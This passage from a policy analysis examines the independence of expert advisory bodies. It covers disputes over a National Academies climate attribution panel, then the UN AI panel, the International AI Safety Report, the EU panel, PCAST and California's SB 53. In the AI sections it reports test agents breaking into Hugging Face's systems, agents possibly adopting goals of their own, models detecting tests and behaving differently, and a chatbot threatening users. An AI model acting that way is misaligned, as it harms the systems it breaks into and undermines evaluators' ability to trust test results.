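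The third piece of work was an update to a 2016 report on extreme event attribution, the practice of estimating how far climate change has altered the likelihood or intensity of a particular heatwave, storm or drought. In 2023 the National Science Foundation gave the Academies nearly $100,000 for the update. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the Bezos Earth Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the banker Robert Litterman also funded it. James Hurrell, an atmospheric scientist at Colorado State University, chaired the panel.

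Such estimates can matter a great deal in court. In June 2021 a heatwave in Portland, Oregon, reached 116 degrees Fahrenheit and killed 69 people. Multnomah County, which includes the city, is suing more than a dozen fossil fuel companies for over $51 billion and cites a study that called the heat "virtually impossible" without climate pollution. Lawyers still have to link that pollution to particular companies and the companies to particular damage. The committee overseeing the judges' manual had warned its authors about this difficulty.

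*Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) traces the dispute to the day of the panel's first meeting in November 2024, when Pielke objected online to two members. One worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental group, and the other with World Weather Attribution, a research network that produces attribution studies. The leaders of both organisations had publicly supported climate lawsuits. Pielke argued that people should not sit on a panel that judges evidence they produce for litigation they support.

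The critics' best point about this panel is that scientists may well overrate their own methods. But a panel on attribution needs people who have done attribution studies. It should therefore be judged on whether it also included enough experts who doubted the methods, which the House Science Committee asked about in April 2026.

In its letter, the committee named two members of the panel. Joyce Kimutai did research for World Weather Attribution and had taken part in a Sabin Center programme for judges. Kevin Reed had received speaking awards for teaching judges in a programme run by the Environmental Law Institute. The committee also noted that only four of the panel's first 36 meetings had been open to the public. It suggested rules like those for federal committees, including the requirement to balance points of view, which Section 15 omits.

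Two people left the panel early. Monica Sanders, a disaster law expert who had once worked for Republicans in Congress, resigned at the first public meeting in November 2024. She was consulting on an international climate case and feared that critics would use public records requests to access her legal work. Delta Merner, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, left on January 2, 2025, the same day a website run by an oil lobbying group repeated Pielke's complaint about her. People with knowledge of the decision told Hiar and colleagues that the Academies had removed her.

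Merner led her group's science hub for climate litigation, so the Academies had a good reason not to appoint her. Her removal may show that public comment worked as intended, or that the Academies gave way to an industry blog. The Academies did not publish their reasons, so outsiders cannot easily tell which.

Kohli writes in *Climate Attribution, Which Was Specifically Developed to Support Litigation* that Burger spoke to the panel about legal uses of attribution in November 2024, and that the final report thanks him without mentioning his law firm. Kohli works for Energy in Depth, the oil industry website that criticised Merner, and says the help from Burger and others appears to break the Academies' conflict policy. That accusation goes too far, since panels routinely hear from interested parties, but leaving out the law firm was a mistake. The disclosure rule for speakers that POGO proposed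 in 2021 might have prevented it.

Critics also point to a briefing agenda that included the question of how the study could "contribute to the application of attribution science" in litigation. The National Science Foundation, a federal sponsor, had raised the legal uses before the Academies chose any members, writing in its funding announcement that the study "may inform legal and financial consequences". The agenda is therefore weaker evidence of a panel trying to help plaintiffs than it would be on its own.

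The report came out in mid-July 2026, after the Academies' usual peer review. It concluded that attribution tools, methods and data had advanced considerably since 2016, and that courts and regulators were using the results far more often. It also acknowledged significant challenges. Doug Kysar, a law professor who has written teaching material for judges on attribution, said in a news article that the report "might matter in litigation". SEEC, a group of House Democrats, republished the article. Other legal experts in it thought the report on its own was less explosive than both sides suggested.

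### Who was behind the criticism?

Hiar and colleagues also investigated the critics. Argus Insight, a research firm founded in 2023 by former Trump White House aides and a journalist, sent at least nine public records requests to universities that employed panel members. It obtained hundreds of pages of internal material for an unknown client. Government Accountability & Oversight, a group that opposes climate lawsuits and is unrelated to the congressional Government Accountability Office, has received at least $1.5 million since 2020 from the foundation of a coal company's chief executive. The American Enterprise Institute, which received $120,000 from the American Petroleum Institute in 2024, says its scholars work independently, and Pielke says he calls things as he sees them. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, has raised over $480,000 from the oil and gas industry since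 2014, about 6 percent of his campaign funds.

Fossil fuel companies had an obvious interest in discrediting the attribution report, and most of this reporting concerns that report rather than the judges' chapter. This financial interest is a reason to check the critics' claims carefully, but it does not make them false. Burger wrote that he would contribute "behind the scenes", and who paid the people who publicised this does not change what he wrote. Critics with an interest in the outcome may even have searched harder for evidence than neutral observers would have.

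The campaign also did harm. Sanders's resignation removed a legal expert with Republican credentials from a panel that critics considered one-sided. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hiar and colleagues that the aim is to intimidate researchers and take personal emails out of context. One panel member, the sociologist Kevin Smiley, learned from a reporter that his university had handed over his emails. Experts who expect this treatment may decline to serve, and those most willing to put up with it could have the strongest views.

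### The threat to federal funding

In May 2026, eleven Republican lawmakers sent the White House a letter asking it to investigate whether to suspend or debar the Academies, which would cut them off from federal funding. *Republican Lawmakers Suggest Cutting Off Funding for National Academies* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when a former White House chief of staff publicised the letter, Russ Vought, the president's budget director, replied "On it".

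Trump went further on July 19, three days after the attribution report appeared, and ordered officials to consider both measures. His post attacked the judges' manual rather than the new report. Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes Defunding National Academies* that Trump claimed biased editions had caused "huge losses" in climate cases. But only the fourth edition had a climate chapter, and the judicial center had removed that chapter within six weeks. The oil companies had also stalled most of the lawsuits before trial.

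Federal money made up nearly half of the Academies' revenue in 2024, according to Zhang's May article, but the House Science Committee put the government's share of their funding at around 85 percent. The lower figure may include income, such as donations and investment returns, that the higher one leaves out. By either measure, debarment would threaten most of the Academies' advisory work.

The climate disputes largely came too late to explain the contracts and staff that the Academies lost in 2025. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes how Trump's cost-cutting team initiated cuts across the foundation, while the White House also chose awards to end. Those cuts came in the spring of 2025, before the Academies announced the greenhouse gas review. The judges' chapter appeared on December 31, 2025, and the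 attribution report more than six months later.

Zhang reports that the National Research Council's total spending fell by 8 percent in 2025 but that some parts of it grew, so the accounts do not suggest a simple punishment either.

| Part of the council's spending | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Direct work, such as committee meetings and staff pay | Down 14% |
| Money passed on to others, such as fellowships | Up 12% |
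| Funds from the National Science Foundation | Down 27% |
| Funds from NASA | Down 20% |
| Funds from the Department of Energy | Up 10% |

The council spent more money from the Department of Energy, even though the department had published the report that McNutt dismissed as biased. This does not prove that the department held no grudge, because an award can pay for several years of work. A spokesperson for the Academies gave the same reason for not using the fall in spending to measure cancelled contracts. The Academies may have lost some contracts late in 2025 because of the greenhouse gas review, but the published totals cannot show that. The National Academy of Sciences ended the year with a surplus of $3.6 million, helped by higher donations, a hiring freeze and almost four times as much income from members' dues.

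In August 2026 the Academies hired HB Strategies, a lobbying firm led by Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator who chaired the subcommittee that funds the National Institutes of Health. The Academies say they want guidance on dealing with Congress and the executive branch on science and technology. They now have a paid advocate in Washington while they try to persuade Republicans that their panels are not advocates. Most organisations facing the loss of their federal funding would also hire lobbyists, and doing so to protect a budget does not mean that panels lobby. The Academies could reduce the difficulty by publishing what the firm asks for and barring it from contact with panels.

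Randy Schekman, who chairs a current Academies study, told Zhang that the leadership had tried to avoid antagonising the administration by keeping a low profile, but that this "did nothing to limit the attacks". The greenhouse gas review, however, was launched nine days after EPA's proposal, which others might not consider keeping a low profile.

Neither the process review nor the funding threat had a known outcome by early December 2026. The Academies had expected to finish the review by the fall. Heins wrote in October that they had not published it, and a December opinion article, National Law Review's *Democrats Promised Cheaper Energy. Their Lawyers Are Working on the Opposite*, mentions only that they had ordered it. In late September, Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies continues to test the suspension* (2026) described debarment as an open question.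 It quoted a lawyer, David Robbins, as saying that such cases get complicated when a president appears to have already reached a conclusion.

The congressional inquiries were also still open. In August, Comer had threatened to compel the Academies to hand over the withheld records, and the House Science Committee had threatened a subpoena over the attribution panel. House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Climate of Bias* (2026) announced a hearing on environmental activists and judges for November 19, which the committee later moved to December 1. Democrats did well in November's midterm elections. If they control the House from January, they will choose the committee chairs and can drop these inquiries, but the executive branch would still decide on debarment.

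## Who advises governments on frontier AI, and how independent are they?

The National Academies published advice on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, while Republicans in Congress were still investigating the Academies' climate work. As with the greenhouse gas review, the Academies chose the subject themselves and used a donor's money.

Companies hold much of the evidence about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Climate science mostly does not have this problem. The few companies that build these models, known as developers, decide who may test them before release and which results to publish. They also employ many of the people who understand the models best. A government can appoint advisers who work for developers and know the technology firsthand, or outsiders who rely on what developers tell them.

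### A rapid study of AI and cybersecurity

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a "rapid expert consultation", which is quicker to produce than the panel studies described earlier. Two university researchers and a member of the National Academy of Engineering from the firm Datica Research wrote it. The Philip and Sima Needleman Family Legacy Fund paid for the programme that produced it.

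Under the statement of task, the document had to address how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders, and what steps governments and companies might take, without offering formal findings, conclusions, recommendations or policy advice. Those requirements are hard to reconcile. When the Academies released the document, they said that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise", with better software and a faster response to threats. An official could reasonably take that as a recommendation.

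Five people gave outside input, including Peter Weinberger of Google and the head of Texas's cyber command. Of the five reviewers, only one came from a university. The others came from security companies, a software industry group and Ballistic Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity firms. Such an investor could gain if governments spend more on security, but this is a small worry because reviewers comment on the draft and do not write it. The National Academies named everyone's employer in the acknowledgements, so readers can see the connection, but did not list financial interests there.

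Section 15 probably did not cover this study, because a donor, not a federal agency, paid for it. Its authors also had no power to demand anything from a developer. That lack of power matters less for cybersecurity than for some other AI questions, because many people outside the developers defend networks for a living and see the attacks. It would matter a great deal in a study of what an unreleased model can do.

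### The UN panel

The largest of the new advisory bodies is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms and write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it.

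More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer.

The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint an artificial intelligence panel, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate, and the Inquirer reported that the Trump administration also objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine abstained because of the member nominated by Russia, who it said helped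 manage a state-owned bank. The panel lists that member, Andrei Neznamov, as a managing director at Sberbank.

The panel first met on March 3 and published its preliminary report on July 1. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist, told reporters at the launch that the members had written it in about a month and a half. The other co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said it contained no recommendations because what is true and what people want are different kinds of thing, and mixing them distorts the truth. The UN therefore gave the policy discussion to a separate meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

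Reporters at the United Nations briefing tested this rule at once. The US government had recently forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its models and had only just let it restore them. One reporter asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Both co-chairs declined to say whether such a body was a good idea. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Another reporter pointed out that climate scientists had spent years describing a problem before governments acted.

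In Pielke's terms, the panel acts as a science arbiter. It could become an honest broker and still avoid telling governments what to do. Bengio's caution is understandable, though, because the United States had already accused the UN of trying to regulate the technology.

An annual report also goes out of date quickly. Ressa told reporters that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. She said the report's figures ran only through May, which already felt like a while ago. The panel can issue shorter briefs between annual reports and published the first one in September.

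### How independent is the UN panel?

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed criticism, arguing in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN group that proposed such a panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

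Tucker and colleagues' first complaint was about the panel's funding. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry, but did not publish the amounts or any conditions. Tucker and colleagues wanted donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody could link one government's money to one piece of work. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, has itself received Omidyar money and disclosed this below the text.

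They also objected that the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. The founding resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and to keep doing so after appointment, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. The European Medicines Agency publishes such declarations in a searchable database. The UN climate panel keeps its members' disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

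The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* shows some of the members' interests. Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. Company employees are a small minority, as most of the other members work at universities or public institutes. But the US Academies would treat each of these four company jobs as a conflict of interest and would have to justify the appointment as unavoidable.

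The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel described the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Google and Meta compete with OpenAI, and Microsoft has invested heavily in it, so panel members from these companies could have had reasons to be too harsh or too lenient. The panel's founding resolution does not require members to step aside in such cases.

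On the day the panel released the brief, Barral was asked about a former Anthropic employee who had said that people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Barral told reporters that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa and Bengio, neither of whom works for a major developer, also called for calmer discussion. There is no sign that Barral was speaking for Google. But Barral's Google affiliation is relevant, and a listener who heard only that a UN panel member had said this would not know about it.

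Company members may also make some of the panel's warnings more believable. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because members had to negotiate hardest over the most contested findings. If employees of Google and Meta accept that nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems, they admit a problem with their own industry's products, and the cheap-talk model suggests that such an admission deserves more weight than a reassurance. But a report written by consensus can leave out a well-supported warning that a few members resist. The panel's disclaimer states only that members broadly agree, so readers cannot tell who resisted what.

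The third complaint, from Tucker and colleagues, was that the panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet relied on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" for its own claims about what AI can do. Their example was an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit research group, so they are not simply company claims, but METR needs developers' cooperation to test models before release. Ressa made much the same point at the launch, saying that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and that everyone else gets what developers choose to share.

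The UN's published account addresses part of this criticism. According to that account, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and no UN office reviews or approves the findings. Three drafting assistants answer to the panel on substance, although the UN University manages them. These arrangements address pressure from the UN, but not from donors or members' employers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments set the rules for the climate panel but left this panel to write its own. When the members were appointed, Britain urged them to publish those rules.

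In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. This strengthens the case for publishing members' interests and the terms of each gift. It does not show that a donor changed the panel's report, and Tucker and colleagues said they had no evidence of capture.

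### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. Its second full edition came out in early 2026, according to RealKM's *AI resources update* (2026). The British government has paid for most of the work and supplies the secretariat. Ninety-six experts took part in the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries).

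That edition was fairly open about disagreement. It separated risks with clear evidence of harm, such as scams and fake sexual images, from those with growing but incomplete evidence, such as AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought serious harm from the second group was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. Tucker and colleagues wanted the UN panel to show its disagreements similarly.

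The bodies are less independent of one another than their number suggests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) builds directly on the international report in assessing the state of AI. It also borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for firm evidence may act too late. The UN panel uses the same phrase. Bengio chaired the international report, co-chairs the UN panel and reviewed a draft of the California report. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, was a senior adviser on the California report and an outside source for the Academies' cybersecurity study.

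The overlap exists because few people know both the technology and the policy. But it also means that when three reports agree on the evidence dilemma, a minister should not count them as three separate confirmations. Bengio also helps lead LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI systems. In the Academies' terms, this looks more like a possible bias than a conflict of interest, and the usual remedy would be to include strong members who see the risks differently.

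### Testing institutes

Government testing institutes produce their own evidence, while advisory panels mostly read evidence produced by others. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, employs researchers who run experiments on frontier models, sometimes before their public release. They might ask a model to break into a simulated company network or check whether it helps a novice with dangerous biology. The US Commerce Department has a similar unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

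A government institute that tests frontier AI models reduces the problem of hidden test results, because the government has the results of the institute's tests even if the developer would rather keep them private. An advisory panel could then ask the institute for its findings and compare them with the company's.

The institutes don't rely on developers for funding, but they are not independent of governments, which set their priorities and could delay an awkward result. Britain's institute also depends on developers' cooperation because it has no general legal power to demand access to a model. A company that disliked one evaluation could offer less access for the next. The institute may also have to keep some details secret to protect a company's technology or avoid helping attackers.

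Testing has another weakness that has little to do with lobbying. The California and UN reports both warned that leading models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in ordinary use. A panel should therefore treat an institute's results as good evidence of how a model behaved in the test, but weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

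Testing AI models and advising governments on them need different people. A testing institute can report that a model broke into a simulated network in eight out of ten attempts, but this does not settle whether a government should delay the model's release. A panel that advises on that question can also criticise the test, which the people who designed it may find harder to do. The international safety report has close ties to the UK's testing institute, which hosts its secretariat. This gives the report's writers ready access to technical staff, but it also makes it awkward for them to assess the institute.

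### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has done the most to give outside experts a way to obtain company information. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A 2025 regulation allows up to 60 members. The Commission selects them from applicants and pays them for their work.

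The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. It can also ask the Commission to demand that a developer provide information the panel needs for its work. The Commission can evaluate a model and appoint panel members to help. No other panel in this section has a comparable legal route.

The EU AI Act requires members of the EU panel to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to declare their interests publicly. The UN panel's members from Google, Meta and Microsoft could not have met the independence requirement while they kept their jobs. The EU panel may therefore know less about how developers work day to day, but it can partly compensate by asking for documents.

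The panel's main weakness is its dependence on the Commission, which chooses the members and decides whether to act on their requests. If the Commission wanted to avoid a quarrel with a large American company, it could decline to act on a request. In that respect, the panel resembles the British committees that advise the departments that fund them. Its independence would be easier to judge if the Commission published each request and alert, along with its own response, after removing any secrets.

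### The president's council

The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology takes nearly the opposite approach. President Trump re-established it in January 2025 with up to 24 members, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) gives its purpose as promoting American innovation and competitiveness. He appointed the first 13 members in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names as co-chairs David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who had both worked on technology policy in the White House.

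All but one of the 13 are leading technology executives, and at least nine are billionaires, according to Scientific American. The exception is John Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics. Several have a direct stake in AI policy:

| Member | Connection to AI |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google, which develops frontier models |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta, which also develops them |
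| Jensen Huang | Runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers use |
| Lisa Su | Runs AMD, a rival chipmaker |
| Larry Ellison and Safra Catz | Senior figures at Oracle, which rents out computing power |
| Marc Andreessen | Invests in AI companies |

Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman, as Fortune (2026) reported, so the council represents some developers better than others.

Presidents have long appointed industry leaders to such councils, and these members know things that a university panel would struggle to learn. Huang can tell a president how quickly Nvidia could increase production. But if the president asks whether to restrict chip exports, his answer could cost the company billions of dollars. Under the definition used at the start, a chief executive who presses for looser controls on the company's own product is lobbying, whether or not they sit on the council.

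Adding people with opposing interests, the usual remedy, would not work well with this membership. AMD and Nvidia compete for customers, but both would like to sell more chips abroad. Ties to several firms do not balance each other when the firms want the same policy, as with seed companies and engineered crops.

Academy membership does not guarantee independence either. Brin, Huang and Su all belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The academy elects engineers for their achievements, and many of them did their work in companies. The council could be a useful source of industry advice if the president also had a panel without these interests. With only one university scientist among its first 13 members, the council cannot provide independent advice as well.

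### California's experts and SB 53

California is the best place to see whether advice on frontier AI changed a law. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators. Several large technology companies lobbied against the bill.

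Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not people used them in risky settings. At the same time, he asked three experts to help the state develop its own approach. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

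Newsom's request for advice passed most of the tests suggested earlier, though it came with a veto and could easily have been a way to delay. He had the power to sign or veto the next bill, legislators were likely to send him one soon, and the experts were free to publish what they found. The experts were not neutral, however. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 a few weeks before the veto, and she runs World Labs, an AI start-up whose investors include Andreessen's firm. The group's report lists contributors' institutions but does not list their investments.

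The group reduced this problem by asking people with other views to review its work. The 24 reviewers of the draft, which appeared on March 18, 2025, included Bengio and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both publicly supported SB 1047. None is listed as an employee of a frontier developer. The group then invited outside comments through a form, and the final report of June 17 includes a section on the feedback and the changes that followed.

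In the final text, Bommasani and colleagues also wrote that evidence had grown since the draft that models could help novices make weapons and that people could lose control of them. Much of this evidence came from the developers. In May, for instance, Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group therefore relied on companies' own reports, but mostly on passages in which the companies admitted a risk.

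The group's general approach was "trust but verify". It drew on the history of tobacco and energy companies, some of which knew more about the harm their products caused than they told the public, though it added that AI companies need not have the same motives. It therefore argued that developers should publish more about their safety practices, that the law should protect employees who report dangers, and that outside researchers should be able to test models without fear of being sued. It also wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents. It took no position on any particular bill.

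On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, written by Scott Wiener, the state senator who had also written SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | The experts' report, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Yes | Favoured more disclosure of safety practices | Yes |
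| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Favoured third-party evaluation | No audit requirement |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Not among its principles | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Not among its principles | No |

The report seems to have had great influence if one compares only the last two columns. Legislators also cited the working group in SB 53's opening findings, and Newsom's office presented the law as a response to the group's recommendations. Wiener added the main disclosure rules in July 2025, three weeks after the final report.

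The SB 1047 column makes the claim look weaker. Every measure shared by the report and SB 53 was already in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. Wiener put whistleblower protection into SB 53 in February, before the experts had published even a draft. Many developers had also started to publish safety frameworks by then, so the law's requirement to publish them partly covered what they were already doing. The legislature did not follow the experts on outside checks, and before the final vote it removed a provision from SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030.

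The report probably influenced the choice among proposed measures more than it added new ones. It made the case for disclosure and left out the parts of SB 1047 that developers disliked most. It also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill that resembled part of one he had vetoed a year earlier. Britain's Council for Science and Technology may have had similar influence when it advised a prime minister to do what officials already wanted to do.

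The report's timing helped a great deal, because it appeared during a legislative session when a bill was already under discussion and Wiener, its author, wanted a version the governor would sign. A milder bill might well have passed without the report, since Wiener had good reason to remove whatever had caused the veto. Interviews with the governor's staff and successive drafts of the bill, with the reasons for each change, could help show how much the report shaped the bill and how much the veto did. On the public record, the report deserves some credit for the form of SB 53, but it is much less clear that California would have had no law without it.

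### The bodies compared

The table covers advisory bodies only, so it leaves out the testing institutes.

| Body | Who asked | Who pays | How members are chosen | Interests declared | Company information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academies' cybersecurity study | The Academies themselves | A donor fund | Three authors, working under the Academies | Employers named | Public material and what outside experts share |
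| UN panel | UN General Assembly | UN resources, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund | Open call, UN shortlist, Assembly vote | Disclosed to the UN, but not published in the July report | Published research and what developers share |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments at the 2023 summit | Mainly the British government | Governments nominate advisers; experts write under Bengio | Employers named | Mostly published research |
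| EU scientific panel | EU law | European Commission | Commission selects from applicants | Public declarations, and no dependence on AI providers | Can ask the Commission to demand it |
| US president's council | The president | Mainly the federal government | The president appoints them | Company roles are public | Members know their own firms, but cannot demand data from others |
| California working group | The governor | No sponsor named in the report's opening pages | Governor chose three leaders, who brought in colleagues | Institutions named, but not investments | Published research and developers' safety reports |

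## Can the academy model work for frontier AI?

Like most of the bodies just compared, a National Academies panel on frontier AI would depend on what developers publish or agree to share. Even if the panel negotiated a careful statement of task and chose its members under strict conflict-of-interest rules, a developer could still decline to show it the most important test result.

Access is the largest obstacle, but there are others. Many of the best experts have jobs, shares or grants tied to developers, or work for groups that campaign on AI safety. Models change too quickly for a normal study to keep up, and some findings are too dangerous to publish. Academies have faced versions of all these problems before, but their usual solutions work better for some than for others.

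### Developers hold the decisive evidence

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares research on technology products to a climate science in which only oil and gas companies held the data, and they had convincing legal reasons to keep it private. Technology products record how people use them, so a company may notice a harm during ordinary business long before anyone outside does. But its researchers generally sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish.

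A company can also influence what outsiders learn without falsifying anything. In internal research on well-being, Meta counted a benefit as statistically significant if chance alone would produce a result that strong less than 10 percent of the time. Collaborative studies of possible harms around the 2020 election used a stricter test, which corrects for the number of outcomes examined. One of them found a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Trump among people who stopped using the platform. The probability of such a result by chance was 1.5 percent before the correction and 7.6 percent after it, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have been significant under the test Meta had used for benefits. Both tests are defensible, but a panel that saw only one of the studies could not know that the tests differed.

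Companies may also avoid creating evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help an opposing lawyer. Four Meta employees have alleged that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children who used its virtual reality products, and that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. If the lawyers did give that advice, it fits disclosure theory's prediction that a duty to reveal results can discourage testing. A panel might therefore request internal records that a developer never created.

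Most of this evidence comes from social media, which researchers have studied for longer than frontier AI, but the incentives look similar. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem, but Casper and colleagues complain that the company never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind it.

A panel can learn a good deal without a developer's files. Anyone can test a released model, and schools, hospitals and police forces can see what people do with it. Developers also admit some risks publicly, and California's experts relied on such admissions. Some developers have started to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their laboratories, with privileges like an employee's, to examine models before release. However, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing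 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensions over publishing the evaluators' findings have already appeared.

So the reply works for released models and for harms that outsiders can see. It is much weaker for a model that a developer has not released or uses only internally, because the developer still decides what outsiders may examine.

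### Experts with something to gain

People who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap for nearly all federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Some top researchers also hold shares. The Academies' rules would keep most company employees off a panel, so the panel would have to rely heavily on universities.

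University researchers have ties to industry too. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study which found that a large majority of the academic computer scientists it examined had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. A grant can affect the evidence without changing anyone's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views and methods already suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. Those scientists publish more and win promotion, so they are more likely to look like obvious choices for a panel. A disclosure form would record their grants but not the proposals the company turned down.

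Experts can also have a stake in finding that AI is dangerous. Someone paid by a campaign for stricter rules would find it awkward to conclude that the rules are unnecessary. Evaluators who work for neither side may still share a point of view. Kalkar and colleagues cite research describing much social and cultural overlap between evaluators and developers' staff, who often have "similar schools of thought" about AI's risks, and warn that this could create a monoculture. Splitting a panel evenly between companies and safety groups would not necessarily help, because both groups might expect AI to become very powerful soon and neglect more ordinary harms.

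Thorough disclosure is a partial answer. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. The paper came from RAND, a research institute, and Irregular, a company that tests AI models and security for developers and governments. It recommended, among other things, better specifications for security testing, which Irregular sells. The disclosure statement names the recommendations that could bring the company business and explains which parts of the research its employees helped to design. RAND gave the reviewers this statement before they read the paper and asked them to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the authors' interests.

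This is more useful than a list of employers. In the coin-jar experiments described earlier, people discounted biased advice too little even after a warning, but RAND's reviewers knew where the bias might be and had the job of looking for it. The conflict remains, however, and an academy could go further by taking evidence from Irregular's staff without letting them write the recommendations.

### Lobbyists and fellows in Congress

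Legislators also hear from developers directly. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Meta and Google lobby on many other subjects, so their totals overstate what they spent lobbying on AI. Legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 2026 by the time the article appeared.

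The four companies' combined $48.5 million is slightly more than the yearly budget, about $45 million in today's money, that the Office of Technology Assessment had when Congress closed it. The congressional audit office has since built a science and technology team of more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the closed office.

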